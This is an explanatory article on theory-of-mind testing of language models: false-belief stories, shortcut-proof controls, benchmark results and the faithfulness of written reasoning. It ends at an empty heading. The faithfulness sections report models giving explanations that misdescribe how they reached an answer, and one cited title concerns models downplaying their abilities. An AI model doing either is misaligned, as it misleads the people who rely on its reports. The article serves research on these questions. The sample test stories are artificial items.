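# Whether language models take other people's perspectives, and whether their written reasoning is faithful

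## Perspective-taking, written reasoning and faithfulness

A false-belief task is a short story in which something changes without a character's knowledge, followed by a question about what that character believes or will do. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble? The correct answer is the basket, because she does not know that Anne moved it. Anyone who answers with the marble's actual location gets the question wrong.

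Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually answer "basket". They may do this by working out what Sally could know, but simpler methods can produce the same answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That text often reads like a good account of Sally's point of view, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Where the task comes from

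Psychologists designed the task for children, but the question behind it goes back to a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, meaning an ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others. According to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, primatologists answered no and set the question aside for a time, but researchers who worked with children took it up. Meanwhile, philosophers including Daniel Dennett had noticed that an animal that correctly predicts where another will search for food may simply know where the food is. To show that it understands belief, it would have to predict that the other animal will search in the wrong place.

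Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into an experiment in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. Their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, reports that none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of this, since 4- to 6-year-olds who went wrong had forgotten the original place in only about 20% of cases. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task for a study of autistic children, and their version, with Sally and Anne, became the standard one.

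The Sally question concerns a first-order belief, which is a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* gives an example. Ayla takes a chocolate out of a drawer and hides it in a toy box. Murat sees her do it as he passes the window, but she does not notice him. Murat will look for the chocolate in the toy box, but Ayla thinks he will look in the drawer. A child who is asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, and instead answers with where he will actually look or where the chocolate is, wrongly says the toy box. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) includes a second-order question about the original characters, "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?"

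Characters can learn things by being told as well as by seeing. In a story from *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, two characters each hear separately that an ice-cream van has moved from the park to the church, and neither knows that the other has heard. A child who is asked where one character thinks the other will go for ice cream should answer "the park", even though both characters know the van is at the church.

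### What counts as taking a perspective

Perspective-taking here means answering from what a character could have perceived or been told, when this differs from what is true. If what the character could know changes, the answer should change too. One correct answer cannot establish this, because a model that always named the original location would pass every story like Sally's.

The remedy is a true-belief control, which repeats the story with one change, so that the character learns of the event and the right answer reverses. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) uses such pairs. In one pair, Alice dyes her brunette hair violet and regrets it, and the question is what colour Jennifer would say Alice's hair is. The right answer is brunette if Alice hides from all her friends, and violet if she phones Jennifer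 at once to tell her.

This standard is deliberately modest. Psychologists have criticised the false-belief task for decades, partly because passing it takes memory and attention as well as a concept of belief. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, add that even in people, scores on the task agree only to a limited extent with other measures of the same ability. They treat the task as a measure of something narrower, sensitivity to what the character knows. They also test whether models can report plain facts of the story, such as where the object is now or who moved it. They call this situation modelling and consider it a likely precondition for tracking beliefs. A model can fail the question about Sally's belief simply because it has lost track of the marble. In the open models they studied,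 accuracy on such facts generally came earlier in training than accuracy on beliefs, and stayed higher.

The word "implicit" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that nobody instructed the model to take a viewpoint, or it can describe how the question is worded. "John thinks the book is in the..." asks for a belief explicitly, while "John looks for the book in the..." leaves the reader to infer it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes the same distinction in tests on people, who report the character's belief either directly or indirectly. The two senses vary independently. A prompt can tell the model to consider what John saw and then ask only where he looks, or it can give no instruction and ask what he thinks. It is safer to keep "implicit" for the wording of the question and to call a model's behaviour "unprompted" when nobody has told it to take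 a viewpoint.

### Three explanations of a correct answer

A model that passes both a false-belief story and its control may be tracking what the character knows. In that case, some part of its computation represents what Sally saw separately from what Anne saw, and the model uses that representation to answer. Psychologists commonly explain human success in this way. In brain scans, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to the same content in an outdated photograph, map or sign, though not every study supports that reading.

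A second possibility is that a model answers the Sally question using a general means of registering that a stored version differs from the present one, rather than one specific to beliefs. Such a model could also answer questions about photographs and copied data, which don't involve anyone's beliefs. Sahin and colleagues wrote stories in which a photographer takes a picture of a food truck on Elm Avenue and the owner then drives the truck to Juniper Lane. The photograph still shows the truck on Elm Avenue. They also wrote prompts using the programming language Python, where a copy of a list keeps its old values after the original changes, while a second name for the same list does not. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, the study found much the same components at work for beliefs, photographs and Python. Its stories were simple and regular, and the method may have missed components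 specific to beliefs.

A model may also be using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test without tracking what the character knows. It might complete the Sally story from memory because the story appeared many times in its training data, or it might name the first location whenever the story contains a phrase like "while she is away". The second rule still gives the right answer on a true-belief control if the control drops the phrase. Shortcuts are hard to exclude even in careful studies. In the belief and photograph stories of Sahin and colleagues, an outdated version always pointed to the location mentioned first, and they needed the Python prompts to distinguish the outdated location from the first one mentioned. Early models such as GPT-3.5 raised the same suspicion because they failed when the classic stories were slightly changed.

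General tracking and knowledge tracking give the same answers on simple stories, and a model that relies on general tracking still takes Sally's perspective as long as its answers follow what she could know. The two should give different answers when a story has more to keep track of. When two characters believe different things, for example, a signal that some stored version is out of date does not identify whose version it is. The two should also differ when a character sees an object moved and is later told, falsely, that it is still in the old place, a case Sahin and colleagues describe as untested.

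### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises in turn. The numbers at a given layer and token position are the model's activations. Much of the revision adds context through attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The numbers for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" appeared earlier. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 48 layers with 40 heads each, for a total of 1,920 heads.

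After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the token after that. A researcher can therefore study an answer without waiting for the model to write it. Rivière and colleagues take the probabilities of the object's starting and final locations at the end of the story and compute

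log₂( p(start) / p(end) ).

If a model gives "basket" a probability of 0.6 and "box" 0.15, the ratio is 4 and the score is 2. The correct score is above zero if the character missed the move, and zero or below if she saw it.

Models can also write text between the question and the answer, called written reasoning or "chain of thought". A user can ask for it with an instruction such as "think step by step", and developers can train models to produce it. Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs.

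Writing out steps lets a model do more sequential computation before it answers. One pass through the layers involves a fixed amount, however hard the question is. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model can get round this limit by recording a partial result as text and then computing further with that text as input. In an idealised mathematical setting, a model that can write a given number of tokens can carry out any computation of that many steps. For a story with several characters and several moves, a model could list who was present at each event and read the answer off the list.

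The model could also write the list and not use it. The story remains in the input, so attention heads can draw on it directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the written reasoning and the other straight from the prompt. On the direct route, the reasoning may look sensible and even agree with the answer without having produced it.

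### Faithful, correct and convincing

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worried about a judge who receives a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the program reached it. They concluded that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model. Answer keys cannot measure it either, because a faithful account of a mistake has to include the mistake. They argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation is an approximation and always loses something.

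Researchers differ on how to separate faithfulness from correctness. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that the written steps matter to the answer, that the answer depend on them, and that they leave out no critical cause. They also list logical soundness, but concede that it is not strictly required because a model can itself reason badly. Nwadike and colleagues treat soundness separately, as validity, which is the cleaner choice. It also fits the measurements in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), where unfaithfulness had no consistent relation to the correctness of the answer across several models and datasets.

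The standard example of a correct but unfaithful explanation comes from addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel computations, one that estimates the rough size of the total and one that determines its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is valid and gives 95, but it is not what the researchers saw. The model gave this explanation after its answer, so it is not strictly an example of reasoning that leads to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe an example of unfaithfulness in that kind of reasoning. A model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the right value, 13, a few lines later without comment. It gets the correct perimeter, although following its written steps would give the wrong one.

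Reasoning can be faithful but wrong. Suppose a model writes: "Sally wants her marble. The marble is in the box. She will look in the box." Suppose its answer depends on the middle sentence, so that changing "box" to "drawer" there makes the model answer "drawer". A reader can then see from the text how the model went wrong: it didn't account for what Sally could have seen.

### Written reasoning as evidence of perspective-taking

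People often treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it worked. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, across all subjects, and estimated that 21.7% rest a central claim on that assumption. In a belief story, a model could write "Sally did not see Anne move the marble, so she still thinks it is in the basket" whether its answer came from tracking Sally's knowledge, from a general comparison of old and present states, or from a remembered story. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, and people have also written many explanations of Sally and Anne. It is still tempting to take such a sentence as a record of how the model worked, because it states exactly what a tester hopes to find.

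The sentence is evidence about the answer if the answer depends on it, for instance if replacing it with "Sally watched through the window" changes the answer from "basket" to "box". A tester would still have to find out why the model wrote the sentence, since it too could have come from a memorised story. Unfaithful reasoning does not show that a model ignored Sally's perspective, because the model may have tracked in its activations what she saw and then written an explanation that describes a different way of reaching "basket".

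## Writing a belief story that shortcuts cannot solve

One correct answer proves little, so testers write several versions of each belief story to ensure that a rule that ignores what the character knows will get at least one wrong. Researchers worked out many of the precautions for writing these stories during a dispute that began in 2023 over whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had really passed such tests.

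### Two ways to make a character wrong

In an unseen transfer, such as the Sally story, someone moves an object while the character is away. In a misleading-container story, the character forms a false belief by trusting the outside of a package. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) gives the example of a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag. She reads the label without looking inside, then calls a friend to describe what she has found. A model that takes her perspective should complete the story with "chocolate".

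The two plots require different knowledge. To follow a transfer story, a model has to keep track of who was in the room at each moment. To follow the popcorn story, it has to know that people believe labels and can't see through an ordinary bag. The plots also allow different shortcuts. A model could pass transfer stories by naming the original place, and container stories by repeating the label. Kosinski used 20 tasks of each kind, and testers should do the same if they can.

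### A worked pair

Suppose a tester writes this transfer story:

> The kitchen has a jar and a drawer. Mira puts her keys in the drawer and goes out to the garden. While she is outside, Tom takes the keys out of the drawer and puts them in the jar. The whole time, Mira is watching a robin on the lawn. Then she comes back for her keys.

The right answer to "Where will Mira look?" is the drawer. The true-belief control changes one sentence to "The whole time, Mira is watching Tom through the window," which makes the jar the right answer.

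The two versions are deliberately alike in everything else. In both, Mira goes outside, the phrase "while she is outside" appears, and she is watching something. If the control had kept her in the kitchen, a model could answer both versions correctly just by checking for phrases about absence. Similarly, if "watching" appeared only in the control, a model could use the word as a signal that she knows about the move.

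In both stories in this pair, the jar is the last place mentioned. For a second pair, the tester reverses the order of the places in Tom's sentence, so that he "puts the keys in the jar after taking them out of the drawer". The table shows the answers that two shortcuts would produce for the four stories.

| Last place mentioned | What Mira watches | Right answer | Rule: name the original place | Rule: name the last place mentioned |
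|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar | A robin | Drawer | Drawer (right) | Jar (wrong) |
| Jar | Tom | Jar | Drawer (wrong) | Jar (right) |
| Drawer | A robin | Drawer | Drawer (right) | Drawer (right) |
| Drawer | Tom | Jar | Drawer (wrong) | Drawer (wrong) |

A model that always names the original place scores 100% on the false-belief stories and 0% on the controls. A model that always names the last place mentioned scores 50% on each.

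A stricter method is to score by pair, giving credit only when a model gets both the false-belief story and its control right. Both rules then score 0%, as does any other rule that does not depend on what Mira is watching, because it gives the same answer to both stories in a pair and the right answers differ. Random guessing between the two places scores 25%. Guessing with a preference for one place does worse. If a model names the drawer with probability p, its chance of getting both right is p(1 − p), which is 16% when p is 0.8. With 20 pairs, random guessing gets ten or more right only about 1.4% of the time.

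The order of the places still needs balancing when stories are scored in pairs. Suppose that in another control Tom phones Mira to say that the keys are in the jar. The call puts a mention of the jar at the end of the story. If the false-belief version ends with the drawer, a model that names the last place mentioned will get both right. To avoid this, Tom can tell her "what he has done", or the call can mention both places. Kosinski did the second in a control where a cousin phones Sam, tells her the real contents are popcorn and warns her not to trust the word "chocolate" on the label. The opening sentence needs balancing too. If half the pairs begin with "a jar and a drawer" and half with "a drawer and a jar", the place mentioned first will be the original one only half the time.

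Some true-belief controls do not reverse the answer. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) uses a control in which the second character moves a different object and the object that the first character hid stays where it was, so the original place is the right answer in both versions. This control exposes a model that names the last place mentioned, as the researchers intended, but a model that always names the original place would get full marks. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B all scored at or near 100% on this test in 2023, so their scores do not rule out that shortcut.

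### Questions about the facts

The tester should also ask where the keys are now and where Mira first put them. A model that answers "the drawer" to every question has lost track of the story, and its correct answer about Mira's belief means little. If a model gets the facts right and the belief wrong, it more likely failed to work out what Mira knows. The tester should ask each question in a new session, because one answer can influence the next.

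In every scenario, Kosinski asked about the real contents as well as the belief. The popcorn task has three true-belief controls: Sam looks inside before she reads the label, the label matches the contents, or her cousin tells her the truth. With the false-belief story, that makes four scenarios, and swapping "popcorn" and "chocolate" makes eight. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to get credit for one task. If every answer were a coin toss, its chance of passing would be 1 in 65,536.

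Sampling a prompt repeatedly shows how consistent a model's answer is and can reveal errors that a single sample would probably miss. Kosinski had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 complete each popcorn prompt 1,000 times. In the false-belief story, Sam told her friend in every completion that the bag was full of chocolate. In the control where she first looks inside and sees the popcorn, GPT-4 still wrote "chocolate" in 11.5% of completions.

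Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the story one sentence at a time, repeating the questions after each addition. After only the opening sentence, which states that the bag is full of popcorn, 98.8% of completions had Sam telling her friend about popcorn. By the end of the story, none did. The same method can locate the sentence where an answer changes. In the Mira story, that should be the sentence about what she is watching.

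### New stories, checked by people

Models have probably seen the famous stories many times, so a tester should write new ones and keep them unpublished until testing is over. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025), GPT-4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 both scored 100% on the famous Sally-Anne story. On randomly generated stories with the same number of events, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. The random stories also differed in content, so memorisation may not account for the whole gap.

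New names and objects help less when the plot stays the same. Strachan and colleagues wrote new items, but they warn that false-belief stories have such a regular structure that a model could still solve them with a simple rule. Future models can also learn from altered plots once they are published. In a footnote to *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) apologised for probably having made this problem worse.

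People should check belief stories before testing models on them, because the stories are easy to get wrong. For *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), trained graduate students reviewed thousands of questions, mostly generated by GPT-5.1. A further reviewer confirmed faults in the wording or answer of about 7% of the questions about an object's location. On questions about second-order beliefs, the two annotators chose the same answer only 72% of the time. If careful readers disagree about what a character believes, the question cannot be used to judge a model's answer.

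Small details of presentation also affect the results. In Ullman's tests, an accidental double space before one sentence changed GPT-3.5's favoured answer from popcorn to chocolate. Tong and colleagues asked the models each multiple-choice question five times with the options in different orders, since some models favour a particular position. With open-ended answers, the tester has to decide in advance what counts as right. Kosinski avoided this by ending each prompt mid-sentence, so that the next word or two would give the answer.

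### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The first version of Kosinski's study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), used 40 false-belief tasks without true-belief controls. An early GPT-3 model, davinci-001, solved about 40% of them. Its successor, davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 70%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds. He rated the best model, GPT-3.5, as comparable to nine-year-olds.

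Ullman replied within weeks. He made eight small changes to one container story and one transfer story from the study. In the transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Seven of the changes give the character a reason not to hold the false belief. The other does not change John's belief but asks about Mark. The table shows how strongly GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong answer when the prompt ended with "believes" or "thinks".

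| Alteration | Wrong answer | GPT-3.5's probability for it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Original container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | Original container | 97% |
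| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Original container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Original container | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. A machine that gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails at 213 × 261 still scores 99%, but it evidently hasn't learned to multiply. By the same reasoning, a model that understood belief would not fail when the bag in the story is transparent.

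The comparison works only if the altered story tests nothing except belief. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the story in small steps to find out where models went wrong, and found that the transparent bag also tests something else. Models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappeared once the story made this explicit. A tester who wants to measure only perspective-taking should therefore write "Sam sees the popcorn" and leave out the clear plastic. This does not explain all of Ullman's results, though. A model needs no knowledge of materials to infer that Sam knows what she put in the bag, or that Mark knows where he put the cat.

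Kosinski revised the tasks twice during 2023, adding the true-belief controls and the swapped versions. Scores fell over the successive versions, with davinci-002 dropping from 70% to zero. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* cites figures that seem to come from an intermediate version, with davinci-002 at 10%, GPT-3.5 at 35% and GPT-4 at 90%. In the final version, the older models solved none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 20% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%.

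Some of that fall comes from strict scoring, not from exposing shortcuts. A model that gets each prompt right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 16 right only 44% of the time. That makes GPT-4's 75% more impressive than it may seem. It is hard to reach such a score by always naming the label or always assuming that the character is mistaken, but a model could still reach it by following more complicated rules. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for further controls against associative learning, like those researchers use with animals.

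Shapira and colleagues tested models on altered stories in 2023 and concluded that the models' success on the standard ones came from shallow rules. They named their study *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues built ExploreToM, a program that automatically searches for difficult stories. GPT-4o's accuracy on the program's stories fell as low as 9%. Because the program looks for stories that models get wrong, that figure is near GPT-4o's worst performance and doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary belief stories.

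### Comparing models with people

Ullman assumed that his alterations would not trouble people, but he did not test this. In late 2023, Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories based on his to 757 adults and to GPT models. The GPT models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but the adults also failed on half of the alterations. The researchers could not tell whether people had followed the familiar script without noticing the change, or had noticed it but not thought through what a transparent container implies.

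Their result makes a model's failure on an altered story weaker evidence that the model cannot track belief, since nobody would draw that conclusion about the adults who failed. But people and models may fail for different reasons. An adult in an online survey may skim a story, for example, but skimming is unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's failures. A model's failure is stronger evidence against it when most adults pass the same altered story, so a tester needs to know the human score on each story, not just the average.

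People and models should therefore answer the same stories, with the same questions and instructions. Strachan and colleagues gave their main tests to both in writing, and recruited about 50 people for each altered story. Each person saw only one altered story, because someone who has just read about a transparent bag will expect a trick in the next story. The model likewise needs a new session for each story. Across the whole study, the researchers excluded 13 people who seemed to have used a language model or had not answered the questions. Online studies now need to check routinely for language model use.

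Kosinski's comparison with six-year-olds falls short of this standard. The children's scores come from earlier studies that used other stories, and none of those children had to get 16 prompts right to pass one task. Comparisons with adults can err the other way, by overstating a model's ability. In *ToMBench* (2024), a set of tests covering eight kinds of task, GPT-4 did better than people on false-belief stories, although its best overall score was about 11 points below the human score. *ToMBench* attributes the false-belief result to the stories' predictable plots. People make careless mistakes on stories like these, so a model can outscore them without being better at following what others know.

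### How models from 2025 and 2026 score

The standard plots no longer separate the best models. For CogToM, Tong and colleagues tested 22 models on more than 8,500 questions covering 46 tasks, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. Most questions from task types used in earlier benchmarks were answered correctly in 90% to 100% of attempts. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, scored above 80% overall, while the Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%. These overall scores include questions about emotions, intentions and sarcasm, so they are not false-belief scores.

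GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about emotions that a character hides, but only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests whether a model can tell what someone knows from what they have perceived. Young children normally learn to do this before they understand hidden emotions. The Mira story depends entirely on the same link between seeing and knowing, so a high total score on a broad test is a poor substitute for matched pairs. GPT-5.1 may also have had an advantage, because it generated most of the questions, and the researchers revised or discarded those on which the annotators disagreed with its answers.

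A model can also answer questions about a story correctly while getting many of the characters' beliefs wrong. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models list what every character believes in 895 stories from *ToMBench*, and compared those lists with the models' answers to ordinary questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, got 80.67% of the questions right, but its lists scored 61.63 out of 100 on F1, which falls when a model leaves out beliefs or adds ones that don't belong. Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character who was absent from an event as knowing about it.

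The two measures can rank models very differently. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, also from 2025, came second on the lists with 58.03 and last of nine on the questions with 53.95%. The list scores are approximate. GPT-5 judged the matches against reference lists written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scores rose by 14 to 19 points when the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead. A model may also leave a belief off its list that it would have used correctly to answer a question. The stories had been public since 2024, which may have helped models answer the questions.

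Getachew and Saparov's program, StorySim, generates new stories instead of using published ones. It fixes a few events and fills in the rest at random. Characters walk between rooms and can see where someone goes only if they are in the same room. In the harder version, a story has 100 events and the question is where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. A matched question covers the same event without mentioning belief: when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?

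All the models did much worse on the belief question than on the matched factual one, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, the Qwen 3.5 models and GPT-5.4, which the researchers ran in March 2026. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the belief question was within 9 percentage points of GPT-4's, despite the years between them. A model can evidently find the relevant event when the question points to it and still fail to use it when the question is about belief. However, the stories always contain a false belief and have no true-belief control, so a model could score well by learning to turn the belief question into the factual one, without working out whether the character was mistaken.

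When GPT-4, R1 and the reasoning model o3-mini named a wrong room, they most often chose the room where the characters had first met. They showed no general tendency to name the latest location, which is the shortcut a tester would probably have guarded against first. Other failures had little to do with perspective. GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, and R1 sometimes wrote so much reasoning that it ran out of space before answering. A tester should count refusals and unfinished answers separately from wrong locations. In a check on difficulty, 12 students averaged 96% over 50 StorySim stories each, so people can follow the rules.

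Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games instead of stories, so the model had to predict an opponent's choices rather than answer questions about a character. They compared 251 people with several models, which they ran between August and October 2025. In one game, the participant plays an employee who repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk, while a program plays an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The program takes into account what the employee expects it to do. GPT-5's average payoff was not significantly different from people's. GPT-4.1 earned much less than people, but matched them when prompted to predict the employer's choice first.

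The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three increasingly sophisticated programs. GPT-5 adjusted to them better than people did. The researchers had replaced the move names with the letters J, Q and Z, because models are biased towards certain moves when they see the usual names. Playing either game well depends on predicting choices from earlier choices, and both sides see the result of every round. So neither game tests whether GPT-5 can work out what someone who missed an event believes.

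## Asking with and without the word "thinks"

Even with balanced stories, an open model's answer can depend on whether the prompt is "Sean thinks the book is in the..." or "Sean goes to get the book from the...", although both have the same right answer. The evidence comes from a method that reads the answer from the model's probabilities before the model writes anything.

### Scoring the next word

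The story stops partway through its last sentence, and the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the two places as the next word. The comparison uses the score introduced earlier, log₂(p(start) / p(end)), which researchers call the log-odds. The score is positive when the place where the character left the object is more probable, and negative when the place where it is now is more probable.

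The table shows invented figures for a story in which Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket.

| Last sentence | Sean and the move | p(box) | p(basket) | Log-odds | Favoured place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sean thinks the book is in the... | Missed it | 0.80 | 0.10 | 3 | Box (right) |
| Sean thinks the book is in the... | Saw it | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 | Box (wrong) |
| Sean goes to get the book from the... | Missed it | 0.30 | 0.60 | −1 | Basket (wrong) |
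| Sean goes to get the book from the... | Saw it | 0.10 | 0.80 | −3 | Basket (right) |

This model gets half the answers right, which is no better than chance. But with either wording, its score is 2 points lower when Sean sees the move, so what he saw does affect its prediction. The wording changes the score by 4 points, which is enough to hide that effect if we only count right answers.

A single chat reply would not show this. Asking a model a question also tests whether it can understand the request and report what it has computed. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested Flan-T5 and GPT-3 models on grammar and word choice, both by asking them and by reading their probabilities directly. Reading the probabilities generally gave similar or better results. They concluded that a model can have the relevant knowledge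 and still fail when asked about it.

The format seems to matter less for belief stories. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, 21 models trained to follow instructions averaged 59.4% when they completed the story and 62% when the task was posed as a question in their usual chat format. The best models did not improve with the chat format.

Log-odds also ignore every word except the two places. Probabilities of 0.006 and 0.0015 produce the same score as 0.6 and 0.15, even though in the first case the model would almost certainly write some other word. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* by having GPT-3 produce its most probable next word. Its accuracy was 73.4%, close to the 74.5% they got by comparing the probabilities of the two places.

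The method doesn't let a model reason in writing, so it is a poor guide to how a reasoning model will answer in normal use. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often restrict. OpenAI removed most of that access for one of its GPT-3.5 models in 2023. Most of the research described here therefore uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Forty-one models and 613 people

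Trott and colleagues wrote 192 stories, with 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios. The versions differ in whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence uses "thinks", which place comes first in the story, and which comes last. They gave the stories to GPT-3 and to 1,156 people recruited online, each of whom read one story and typed the missing word.

The 613 people the researchers kept in the analysis were right 82.7% of the time, compared with GPT-3's 74.5%. This human score has become the standard comparison for these stories, but it depends on which people are included. The researchers excluded others mainly for answering incorrectly when asked where the object was at the start or end, which 513 people did. Among all the people who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Most of the wrong answers to the factual questions named neither place,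 so many of those people were probably not paying attention. Still, GPT-3 missed at least one of the factual questions on 14% of the stories.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* repeats the test on 41 open-weight models from five families, most of them released in 2023 and 2024. For each model, the researchers tested whether the log-odds depended on what the character saw, after allowing for the wording and the order of the places. They also corrected for running 41 tests. Fourteen models passed, and in all of them the log-odds moved in the right direction.

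A model can pass this test without high accuracy, as the invented example shows. Average accuracy across the 41 models was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best score was 74.5%, from versions of OLMo 2 13B, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). For every model, what the character saw still helped to predict people's answers after the researchers accounted for the model's log-odds. The models' predictions therefore did not fully capture how people's answers depended on the character's knowledge.

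Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor training to follow instructions had a significant effect in the same analysis. However, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat the 32-billion-parameter version, and seven additional models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%.

A larger model size also seems to help only when the model is trained on enough text. Rivière and colleagues found that Pythia 12B, trained on about 300 billion tokens, performed at chance on the same stories. OLMo 2 13B is about the same size but was trained on 5 trillion tokens.

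### How the verb changes the answer

GPT-3 leaned towards the original place after "thinks" and towards the current place after "goes to get". In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, including several from 2025, on the same 192 stories. With "thinks", the models did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones.

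The researchers estimated this crossover at 2.07, with a 95% interval from 1.70 to 2.46. This figure is also in log-odds, but it uses natural logarithms and the odds of a correct answer. Replacing "thinks" with "goes to get" therefore multiplied the odds of a correct answer by a factor about eight times larger on true-belief stories than on false-belief ones.

The pattern is easier to see in individual models. The next table shows how often OLMo 2, at the end of its main training, names the original place, calculated from the accuracies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report. A model that follows what the character knows should name that place in nearly every story where she missed the move and in almost none where she saw it.

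| Parameters | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

The 13-billion-parameter model scores higher on false-belief stories with "thinks" than with "goes to get" (94% against 54%), but its answers depend less on what the character saw. Seeing the move lowers the share of answers naming the original place by 13 percentage points with "thinks", compared with 44 points with "goes to get". Part of this difference may arise because shares close to 100% leave little room for an effect to show, so the log-odds are worth checking too.

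The 32-billion-parameter model distinguishes the two situations better than the smaller models with either wording, but it still names the original place in 65% of the "thinks" stories where the character watched the move. Across the 17 models, larger models did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones, so a study that tested only false belief would have shown steady improvement with size.

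The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. Averaged over the four conditions, the 13-billion-parameter model scores 64% here, while *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports 74.5% for the model's finished versions. The studies tested the model at different points in its training and computed word probabilities differently. Kouwenhoven and colleagues corrected for cases where a place name could be the start of a longer word, such as "cup" in "cupboard".

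### When the effect appears, and what further training does to it

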